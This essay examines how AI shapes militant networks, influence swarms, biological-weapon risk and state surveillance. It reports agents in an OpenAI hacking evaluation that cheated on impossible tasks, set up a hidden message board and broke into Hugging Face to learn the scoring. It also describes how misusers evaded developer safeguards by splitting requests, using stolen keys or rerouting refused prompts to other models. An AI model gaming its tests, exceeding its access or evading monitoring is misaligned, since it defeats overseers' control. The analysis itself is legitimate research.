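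In Nigeria, the organisations that took up AI most thoroughly had commanders who could set up a unit and order people to attend its classes. Boko Haram's experience therefore fits poorly with the idea that loose networks innovate while hierarchies lag behind. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones would have expected this, since they counted poor learning among the weaknesses of clandestine networks. Broekaert and Clarke question the related belief that militants almost always out-innovate the bureaucracies chasing them.

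### Rockets, drones and skills from war zones

Anthropic also found that an armed cell in northern Yemen had used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, managing several copies of it as if they were a small team. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the rocket had failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell ever had a working weapon. Separately, a group of Russian freelancers used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets and detonate without a human decision. They had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real hardware.

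Armed groups can also acquire new capabilities without AI. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Most of that growth came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The cartels used drones that anybody could buy, and learned to fly and arm them. A count that began in 2023 might have made the increase look like an effect of AI.

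This kind of practical skill often comes from war zones. Kempkey and colleagues argue that conflicts teach people to use equipment under fire and get round an enemy's countermeasures, skills they could not learn from a downloaded program. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the rebel group that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. But the group had been making its own drones since 2019, and Ukraine's help seems to have played only a modest part. In 2025 Ukrainian investigators were examining reports that people linked to Latin American cartels had joined the country's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. Those reports came too late to explain the growth in Mexico.

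Kempkey and colleagues expect skills from war zones to raise the success rate of attacks more than the number of attempts, because training makes people better at violence without making more of them want to commit it. They have seen no case so far of AI capabilities spreading this way.

VOX-Pol's *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* suggests that the lack of dramatic AI attacks may not last. It describes a pattern in which militants first do badly with a new consumer technology, while its makers keep improving it for ordinary customers. The militants' success rate then jumps, and companies and governments respond. The motorcycle deaths in Nigeria look like the early stage. Not every technology has to reach the later stages, and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier without transforming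 terrorism overnight.

### Biological weapons

The worst harm people fear from AI misuse is a biological attack, and researchers have tried to measure directly how much AI would help someone prepare one. In the best-known early trial, published by RAND in January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest gave teams of three up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack in a fictional scenario. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the chatbot made no statistically significant difference. There were only about a dozen teams, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the chatbots dated from 2023. OpenAI ran a trial with 100 people at about the same time and found a small improvement that could have been chance.

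Newer models did much better on written tests. In 2025 the research group SecureBio published a test of practical laboratory problems in virology. Expert virologists got about 22 per cent of the questions right in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 per cent. In a small trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people with only internet access scored 25 per cent on a planning task, and people who also had the model scored 63 per cent.

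A second RAND publication, by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey in December 2025, concluded that current models could guide a user through technical processes involved in making a biological weapon. As Kempkey and colleagues point out, this study and RAND's 2024 trial used different methods and measured different outcomes, so the later conclusion does not simply reverse the earlier one. Brent and McKelvey examined what the models could explain, whereas the 2024 trial compared what people produced with and without them.

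*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a series of standard biology tasks in a laboratory. About 5 per cent of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the group with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but too few people finished for the trial to rule out either a small benefit or no benefit.

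These studies suggest that AI models, at least those of mid-2025, helped novices a lot with written tasks but little with lab work. Today's models are considerably stronger. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

In 2026 Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research, none of which involved a terrorist group. The users were working scientists, several of them on state-backed programmes, and Anthropic does not allege that they intended harm. One spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safety filters blocked this subject on the stronger models, so the researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest ones, which mostly helped with data analysis and editing. Another user took about an hour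 to draft a complete grant application for work on pox viruses. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use by institutions linked to hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Dangerous biology therefore seems to be the area where AI has helped states and well-equipped laboratories more than small groups. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons before and after 2001 and never got a usable one. A chatbot can supply some of the expertise it lacked, but not a laboratory or years of practice. Under the formula this is limited comfort, because even a rare success that killed millions would outweigh all the extortion described above.

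### What developers cannot see

Most of this evidence comes from developers monitoring their own services, and criminals have several ways to avoid detection. Some divide a project into small requests that each look innocent. The French-speaking hacker worked for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his requests seemed to come from them. One platform served dozens of biologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the platform's operator in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

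Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. The developer sees almost nothing of what people do with it, because it receives no record of the questions or answers, and it has no user accounts to close. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences was also running an open-weight model on an internal network at the same time. Boko Haram's fighters used ChatGPT, Grok and chatbots from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for download.

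The published cases are a biased sample. They include more clumsy criminals than careful ones, and Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users. They also include more users of Claude than of any other model, because Anthropic publishes the most detail. Reported misuse could rise because criminals are doing more, because developers are looking harder, or both, and it could fall because criminals have moved to models that nobody monitors. Juelich learned about Boko Haram's AI units by interviewing people who had left them, about two years after the events.

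## Does AI remove the weaknesses of leaderless networks?

Boko Haram's commanders ordered members to attend classes on AI. Nobody in a leaderless network can give such an order, but each member can still use a chatbot. AI might make up for some of the weaknesses that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones found in armed networks, which struggle to find information, make decisions, trust and recruit people, grow, and stay hidden.

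### Information

A secret network has no central file. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones point out that its members also tend to live cut off from ordinary society, partly because underground leaders limit their outside contact to keep them loyal. Members get little news and have no reliable way to check whether a message is genuine.

A chatbot helps a leaderless network a lot with outside knowledge. It can translate a document or explain how an engine works, and nobody has to introduce it to the group. It helps much less with what other members know, because it can only draw on its training, the web and the files it is given. To use it to find out which safe house is free tonight, members would have to give it a list of safe houses, creating the central file they had avoided for fear of the police.

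### Decisions

AI is quite good at writing statements that a group can agree on. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* in which small groups of British people wrote their opinions on political questions. An AI model drafted a statement for each group and revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. A tool like this might have combined the scattered discussions in Gezi Park into one proposal.

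However, adding many AI agents to a discussion can make agreement harder. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI agents to describe an abstract shape to random partners over 40 rounds, and measured how similar the descriptions became. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the final descriptions were 8 per cent more alike than in an all-human group. They were 23 per cent less alike when agents made up a third of the group, and 14.5 per cent less alike when agents made up half. Agreement recovered when agents made up three-quarters, but in those groups the people had moved towards the agents' wording. Groups led by humans talked about a sitting rabbit, while groups led by agents listed triangles and squares.

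Describing a shape is very different from deciding whether to accept a government's offer, and nobody in either experiment had to carry out a decision they disliked. Like the kidnappers in Quebec, a network with a well-worded proposal may still have nobody entitled to make the final decision. A network could agree to obey an AI arbitrator, but the arbitrator would then be a central authority, and whoever wrote its instructions would have considerable power over everyone else.

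### Trust and recruitment

The more dangerous the activity, the more people rely on those they already know. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones cite research showing that close family ties held together entire heroin trading chains from Turkey to western Europe, and that heroin users shared drugs and information with fewer people than marijuana users did.

AI could help a network find more candidates. A militant group could approach sympathisers through invented characters, as the Chinese studio did with its dating apps. But the group would still have to work out which candidates were informers, and police can invent characters too. In April 2025, 404 Media and *Wired* reported that Pinal County in Arizona had agreed to pay $360,000 for software that runs AI personas to gather intelligence on suspects. The software had not led to any known arrests. Still, if one officer can run dozens of convincing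 identities, a careful group should trust online strangers less and rely more on friends and relatives.

Separate armed groups have the same difficulty working together. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could help them find partners, identify complementary skills and coordinate the timing of their attacks. Some groups already help each other without sharing an ideology. AI might also let a state build up allied militias faster than Iran, which spent four decades training, arming and funding its own.

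Kempkey and colleagues have not seen AI enable cooperation between groups that was impossible before. With low confidence, they judge such cooperation unlikely in the near term, because distrust, ideology and competition still keep groups apart, but a "realistic possibility" later. Their example of Iran describes a state directing its clients, so even if the forecast comes true, the gain may go to a centralised sponsor.

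### Scale

AI could help leaderless networks most by making it easier for them to grow. Cheap communication made messages less expensive to send but no quicker to read. If each member of a 50-person all-channel network sends one message a day to all the others, and each message takes two minutes to read, everyone spends 98 minutes a day reading. With 200 members, it would take more than six and a half hours. An AI assistant that picked out the few messages a member needed could cut this to a few minutes, which would make large all-channel networks far more practical than email did.

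But networks also break up as they grow because their members want different things. The Palestinian Liberation Front, founded in 1959, joined other militant groups in 1967 to form a larger organisation. It broke away in 1977 and split again in 1983 and 1985, into factions that supported the Palestine Liberation Organization, Syria and Libya. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones count it among numerous networks that fractured as they tried to expand. Those factions understood each other's positions well enough, so better AI summaries of their messages are unlikely to have kept them together.

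### Secrecy, and why small groups may gain more

AI may help very small groups more than networks, because it can replace members as well as connect them. Every member of a secret group might be arrested, boast to a friend or change sides, so a group that needs fewer people has fewer ways to be found.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that each member has a 5 per cent chance each year of exposing the whole group, and that these risks are independent. The chance that a group of 20 stays hidden for a year is then 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If AI lets three people do the same work, the chance rises to 0.95^3, or about 86 per cent.

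The three also face a new risk, that the company providing the AI will notice and expose them. If the chance of this is 30 per cent, the group's probability of staying hidden falls to about 60 per cent (0.86 × 0.7), still well above the twenty's 36 per cent. The three would remain safer than the twenty until the chance of exposure by the provider reached about 58 per cent. Doing the work of twenty might also increase each member's individual risk, but even with the provider's 30 per cent included, that yearly risk could rise from 5 to 20 per cent before the advantage disappeared.

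The example assumes that one mistake exposes everybody, which is unfair to networks. Suppose instead that the twenty are split into four cells of five, and that the cells know nothing about each other. Each cell has a 77 per cent chance of staying hidden, so the chance that at least one stays hidden is 99.7 per cent. But the chance that all four stay hidden is still 36 per cent, so a plan that needs every cell will probably fail. The small group with AI is therefore best at completing a plan that needs everyone involved, although the divided network is best at making sure that something survives.

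Small groups can gain this much only where AI can do the missing members' work. It can do much of the work in hacking, fraud and propaganda, which people do on a screen. Kempkey and colleagues point out that today's AI agents cannot get past the checks on chemical purchases or place a device inside a guarded building. Three people also cannot tax a village or fill a square, however good their software.

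### When the provider notices

Some groups have been exposed through their use of AI. In August 2026 OpenAI described how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led it to a much larger Russian influence operation. The operators had built a website of copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned their ChatGPT accounts.

But a ban does not necessarily end an operation. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian group that OpenAI had already written about in October 2024. A year later the group was trying to use ChatGPT again and making videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different AI models for different stages of their work, so that each provider sees only part of it. The 30 per cent in the example must therefore refer to detections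 that expose the group, which are rarer than account closures. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this risk.

### AI influence swarms

One person with enough AI agents can also imitate a network. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared goal, vary their wording, adapt to how people respond and work across several platforms with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same message, which made them easy to detect. A swarm could join a local parents' group and talk about schools for months before bringing up a candidate.

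Most of the evidence that swarms can coordinate comes from simulations. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small social network, with 10 AI agents promoting a politician and 40 playing ordinary users. In one version the ten promoters knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to vote on strategy. The promoters who knew their teammates but held no votes coordinated almost as well as those who voted. They reposted each other's messages and converged on the same story without any human telling them to. *IO Factory* (2026) describes a much larger simulation, with up to 10,000 AI operators and 100,000 simulated civilians. Because both studies simulated the ordinary users as well, neither can show how a swarm would affect real voters.

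In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 participants discuss questions in a group chat with three AI agents. Participants changed their opinions on factual questions faster and further when all three agents consistently disagreed with them than when the agents were divided. The effect was weaker and less consistent on questions of value, such as which policy to prefer. Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected they were working together and held on to their original views more firmly. The experiment took about half an hour, so it cannot show whether opinions would stay changed or what effect months of contact would have.

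Real influence campaigns have achieved little so far. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the content from Russia's 2016 operation there, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could overcome the limits of relying on human staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than human manipulation. Only about 1 per cent of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, though well-made AI text may escape classification. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that some posts from a single AI-generated batch received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none, and concluded that using AI was probably not the decisive factor. It found that most posts from another operation drew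 little or no response and that the operation never spread beyond one platform.

Researchers disagree about how far this will change. Garcia and Giordano (2026), in *Irregular Warfare, Part Two*, argue that AI already lets hostile actors coordinate very large numbers of participants across vast networks, but they offer no measurements, and their examples are China, Russia and Iran. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, treats AI swarms as a plausible development whose full capabilities are still emerging. It finds that AI could strengthen organised, state-led propaganda in Ethiopia, and that a shortage of training data in local languages may hold back fully automated campaigns.

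A swarm is a poor example of a leaderless network, because one operator can run thousands of personas, rewrite their instructions or switch them off. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a small-scale version, in which accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write posts attacking American data centres in the voices of Americans from many backgrounds. The posts appeared to come from independent citizens, but someone was directing the operation.

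### When AI agents formed a network themselves

In July 2026, AI agents formed a network although nobody had told them to cooperate. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. Some agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave messages for each other through a shared software store, and set up a message board.

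For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

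The agents overcame some weaknesses that trouble human networks. Free-riding was one of the standard criticisms of networks, but many of these agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Over 90 per cent of those active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. The agents invented personal mailboxes and rules for claiming a job or telling others to wait. METR concluded that together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

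The agents also ran into familiar problems. In the web version of the report, Redwood Research describes agents overwriting each other's work, and one giving the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one of them trusted a signature without checking it. Some agents also became hubs. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others took charge of the attack.

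In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including every attack coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators may explain the drop, but the attack had also produced nothing useful about the scoring, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable, and the records missed a small part of the activity.

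These agents were also unusually well suited to cooperation, because many were copies of the same model, they had similar goals, and none could go to prison. Human networks cannot count on these advantages, so the case is better evidence that AI agents can organise themselves than that AI will help people do so. It also suggests that hubs can form among agents with no chain of command and almost free communication.

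### Do open movements gain more?

Movements that work in public avoid several of the problems described above. They can keep a shared archive, use any company's AI model under their own names, and let members check summaries against the original messages. They also have no secrets for an AI provider to discover.

Kenyan protesters used AI in June 2024, when young people organised against a tax bill, mostly on social media and without recognised leaders. Software developers built a chatbot that answered questions about the bill, and another that listed corruption allegations against politicians. President William Ruto withdrew the bill on 26 June, the day after crowds broke into parliament and police shot protesters dead. The chatbots probably helped people understand the bill, but there is no good evidence that they affected the outcome. The movement still had nobody who could negotiate when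 the government then proposed a national forum, because many protesters refused to name representatives.

Open movements can also need some secrecy, because governments punish people who protest under their own names. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, journalists used two AI-generated presenters to report on the arrests that followed, so that no reporter had to appear on camera. This hid the reporters' faces, but they still had to protect their sources and their own messages.

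Schroeder and colleagues think that AI tools, if people disclose that they are using them, could widen civic participation, for example by helping those who lack time or do not speak the main language. But they doubt that honest movements can match malicious swarms, because honest movements cannot impersonate or deceive people. Software that looks for coordinated accounts may also mistake a genuine burst of activism for a swarm, and opponents can accuse real people of being bots. Schroeder and colleagues warn that if users stop trusting strangers online, attention may shift to celebrities, politicians and big brands, leaving ordinary participants with less influence.

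Fake crowds could also make real ones less persuasive, which would worsen the problem that Tufekci saw in crowds gathered through social media. A government may soon learn almost nothing from ten thousand supportive posts, since one person with an AI swarm could have written them all. Nepal's protesters were able to choose a candidate on Discord partly because the army and the president believed that many real people supported the poll, and had seen those people in the streets the day before.

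## Does AI strengthen or weaken the state?

Governments can use the same AI models as the people who resist them, but may adopt the models more slowly. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, Samuel Hammond argues that this lag could leave the United States close to a failed state by the 2040s. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which argued that people need a powerful state to stop them from fighting one another.

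Hammond starts from transaction costs, as Coase did. A city licenses taxis partly because passengers cannot check every driver themselves. Ride-hailing apps made drivers easy to find and rate, and by Hammond's figures, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. He thinks the apps also took over the city's job of governing the trade, and he expects AI to do the same to many other public services, with families leaving state schools for AI tutors and neighbourhoods running their own surveillance drones. But New York's experience suggests the state may keep more of its role than that. The city's taxi commission also licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 it approved minimum pay for them, after the city had capped the number of ride-hailing cars.

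People could also use AI to evade or swamp public institutions. Hammond expects AI accountants to make tax affairs so complicated that the tax service can audit hardly anyone. He also expects AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm the courts, and regulators to enforce only a small fraction of their rules. Liberal governments would struggle to respond with the same tools because their constitutions limit what they may do. Hammond gives the example of a near-perfect AI lie detector. An American suspect could refuse to face it in court, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of a job interview, and the law against this would be almost impossible to enforce.

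Whether AI-written submissions swamp an institution depends on how it responds. Suppose a planning office receives 1,000 objections a month and spends two hours on each, for a total of 2,000 hours. If AI lets residents write 5,000 objections with no more effort, the office needs 10,000 hours and falls far behind. If the office also uses AI and cuts the time per objection to 20 minutes, it needs about 1,700 hours, fewer than before. Some work cannot speed up like this because the law requires a person to hear the case. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) describes another limit in countries where citizens can force a public vote. AI makes it easier to draft proposals and mobilise supporters, so votes may become more frequent while voters deliberate less about each one.

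Hammond forecast that between 2024 and 2027 AI would cut office jobs much as the downsizing of the late 1990s had, AI agents would leak onto the internet and infect computers, and governments would rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came fairly close to the forecast about leaks. But most executives still report no effect on jobs, and the American government has left the big data centres in private hands. Hammond expected tax audits to collapse and the courts to be overloaded between 2032 and 2035, so it is too early to check those forecasts.

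### The printing press and the telegraph

Hammond starts by assuming that AI will destabilise societies at least as much as printing did. He points to the English Civil War, which began in 1642, just as the number of printed works was taking off. Cheap print helped religious dissenters find each other and made people more aware of neighbours who disagreed with them. Control of the press collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced it, not in 1643, as Hammond says. In 1643 Parliament tried to recover control by bringing licensing back.

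Printing was also only one cause of the war. Presses had been in England since the 1470s. Charles I had quarrelled with Parliament over taxes and with the Scots over religion. Other countries had presses but fought no civil war in the 1640s.

The bigger difficulty with the printing analogy is that, as Hammond accepts, printing eventually helped to consolidate the modern nation-state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, attribute this partly to printing making it easier for governments to keep records. If AI follows the same course, we should expect a period of disorder and then stronger states. Hammond's forecast for the United States stops in the 2040s with the country in fragments, so the analogy supports the first half of his forecast better than the second.

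Hammond also cites a study that fits his argument poorly. Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the American federal government between 1817 and 1905, when railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times. These connections made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials, and the bureaucracy grew as a result. Walmart's satellite links similarly helped its headquarters monitor distant stores a century later. Netwar theory, by contrast, expected cheap communication to make hierarchies harder to run.

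### The narrow corridor

AI could also make the state too strong. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put both dangers into one framework in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They compare the power of the state with the power of society, which is people's ability to organise and push back. A state much stronger than society becomes despotic, while a state much weaker than society cannot protect people from each other. Freedom survives only in the corridor between the two, where each side is strong enough to check the other. The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, so a country has to keep adjusting to stay inside it. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, whose 26 cantons largely run their own affairs under a capable state, with Afghanistan, where mountains and clan loyalties have long obstructed central government.

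Bullock and colleagues use the framework to describe two ways artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end a free society. They define AGI as AI that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. In the first, the "despotic Leviathan", the state uses AGI to watch and control everybody. In the second, the "absent Leviathan", the state loses its authority because AGI has spread faster among citizens, companies and criminals than through its own offices.

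The despotic failure does not require new laws. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall its self-driving software because the company had designed it to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Many human drivers do the same, and police seldom punish them. Software made every such stop visible to the regulators, who could then insist on perfect obedience. Bullock and colleagues worry that AI would let a government treat people the same way, by having software watch every street camera continuously instead of asking an officer to look at the footage after a crime.

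The absent Leviathan would result from the opposite process, in which people use AI to make their affairs harder to understand. They might set up intricate financial structures or invent identities, and billions of AI agents might do more business than any government agency could follow. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", using the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how easily a state can see and measure its society. Electronic payments, for example, helped the Indian government suppress black markets, while cryptocurrencies gave criminals a new way to move money. Police later largely caught up by learning to trace bitcoin.

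The framework is more useful for describing dangers than for predicting which will arrive, since almost any outcome fits one side or the other. A country can also face both dangers at once, as Myanmar does under a repressive military government that does not control all its territory. To forecast with the framework, we need to know who is adopting AI faster.

### Are governments slow to adopt AI?

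Governments use AI widely but not deeply in ordinary administration. According to Bullock and colleagues, the US government's 2023 inventory listed more than 1,000 uses, such as forecasting crop yields, processing documents and answering the public's questions, but none involved AI agents carrying out varied and complex tasks alone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that eleven agencies had increased their uses of generative AI from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. These counts show rapid growth from a small base, but a chatbot counts the same as a system that handles millions of tax returns.

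A government can buy an AI system and still use it badly. In one trial that Bullock and colleagues describe, an AI model identified fake companies set up only to cheat on tax, and inspectors visited and confirmed that the companies were not there. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up the model's warnings.

The boldest announcements about automating the state come from governments that face little opposition. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates promised this year to hand half of federal government operations to AI agents within two years. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. There is little evidence yet of what either government has carried out.

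Policing, censorship and espionage are different. According to Feldstein and Joshi, a small number of repressive states, led by China, accounted for most use of AI in these areas in 2021, but the technology has since spread widely. The Insider, a Russian news outlet in exile, reports that Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Turkey and Belarus are building AI into their systems for controlling citizens. A Chinese state-sponsored group was also among the first attackers known to have used AI agents for most of a hacking campaign. By 2025, even a county in Arizona was paying for AI personas.

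The private sector's lead over government is smaller than Hammond's argument requires. Even among large American firms, most were not using AI in October 2026. Governments can also slow private use, as the United States did with its export order on Anthropic's models in June. Tax offices and regulators in democracies do seem to lag, as Hammond expected. He thought China would respond to AI by tightening control, and he had little reason to expect its security agencies to lag.

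These two trends can occur in the same country. According to a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state while giving would-be autocrats more precise surveillance. A government might then lose some of its ability to regulate technology companies even as it gets better at finding protesters.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

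Some of the best evidence that AI helps a government control its people comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether local unrest leads Chinese authorities to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether the AI then reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues used a database of events extracted from news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019.

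Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their areas. Beraja and colleagues used changes in the weather to test whether the technology worked. Simply comparing areas that had bought a lot with areas that had bought little would have been misleading, because authorities buy most where they expect trouble. Weather affects how likely people are to protest, but the authorities do not control it. When conditions favoured protest, unrest rose less in areas that had already bought more facial recognition.

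The firms that won the contracts also benefited, later developing more new software for commercial customers as well as the government and becoming more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues found no detectable harm to AI firms without contracts. They conclude that autocracy and AI innovation may reinforce each other, since AI protects the regime and the regime's spending improves the AI.

The database behind these results depends on news reports, and Chinese censors try hardest to suppress news of collective action, so some of the missing protests may have happened but gone unreported. The data also end in 2020, two years before protests against covid restrictions broke out in many Chinese cities. The paper shows that facial recognition made unrest less likely, but not that it can prevent unrest entirely.

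### Did digital repression rise?

For the rest of the world there are only broad indices. The mean of Feldstein and Joshi's index of digital repression rose between 2021 and 2025, with increases in countries with a mild record, such as Italy, Argentina and the United States. The number of countries above the mean also rose, from 86 to 91. But if Feldstein and Joshi compared each year's scores with that year's mean, this count is weak evidence of a trend, because it would have stayed the same if every country's score had risen by the same amount.

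Feldstein and Joshi blame AI for much of the rise because it lets security services search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people could. They add that as AI gets cheaper, governments with small budgets can afford it too. That is plausible, but the index covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, and a government can do a good deal of all four without AI. Iran's shutdowns, for example, relied on control of a gateway.

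Opponents of governments have used the same technology. Feldstein and Joshi give the example of Hungary, where exposing corruption and reaching voters outside the state-controlled media helped to remove a powerful incumbent. They conclude that autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption. Repression can rise at the same time, because a government that cannot keep its secrets may put more effort into watching the people who reveal them.

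### The limits of prediction

A government that wants to stop protests before they start has to predict who will cause trouble. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that no system can do this without making serious mistakes. Every such system needs a threshold at which it labels somebody a risk. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also labels more innocent people, who may turn against the regime, while raising it misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the "calibration dilemma".

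Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, and classifies both threats and innocent people correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police can ignore most of the alarms, which makes the system useless, or investigate them all and anger thousands of families. Raising the accuracy to 99.9 per cent still leaves about 1,000 false alarms.

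Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that better AI will solve the problem. People learn which words and journeys attract attention and avoid them, so the system is always trained on outdated behaviour. Local officials give it figures that will please their superiors. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a study of Chinese censorship, which found that AI was less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression, because frightened people reveal less about what they think. The loss of accuracy was greatest in a crisis, and more data did not easily fix it.

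China's pandemic controls are Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example. Each person had a "health code" on their phone, which turned red if the system classed them as a risk. A red code could confine them to their home. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, people in many cities demonstrated against the restrictions, some holding up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government lifted most of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such sudden changes "threshold whiplash". The example is a weaker test of AI than it seems, because the protesters were angry about lockdowns, which people would have hated even without any software. The government also stayed in power and punished some of the protesters.

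Cameras failed more clearly in Iran, where the authorities had installed AI-driven ones to catch women who broke the dress code. Many women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well in other settings. It can recognise a person whose photograph the police already have, filter content with predictable features, and sort leads for officers to check. This helps explain why facial recognition reduced unrest in China, since identifying someone who was at yesterday's protest is much easier than predicting who will be at tomorrow's. They add that people who believe the cameras see everything will censor themselves even if they are wrong. They call this the "panopticon bluff", and think it fails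 once people have seen the system make obvious mistakes.

Their argument rules out a perfect police state, but a dictator may not need one. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept files on millions of people, nearly all of them harmless, and the regime lasted forty years. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, argued that AI lets rulers match or improve on the Stasi's methods with far fewer resources. Cheap AI also makes it practical to check each alarm again. If a second system were 99 per cent accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. Real systems would share many mistakes because they would learn from the same data, so the gain would be smaller.

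Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, also reject the idea that AI simply helps autocracies and harms democracies. But the evidence does suggest that AI makes it more dangerous to be a known opponent. Police are most likely to have organisers and repeat protesters on file, and even a leaderless movement depends on some of them as hubs.

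### Could rulers do without their people?

Surveillance helps a ruler control people he still needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen if AI removed that need. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and fill the army. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security services, and those people can refuse orders. If AI does these jobs, much of the pressure on rulers to serve their citizens disappears, although elections may continue.

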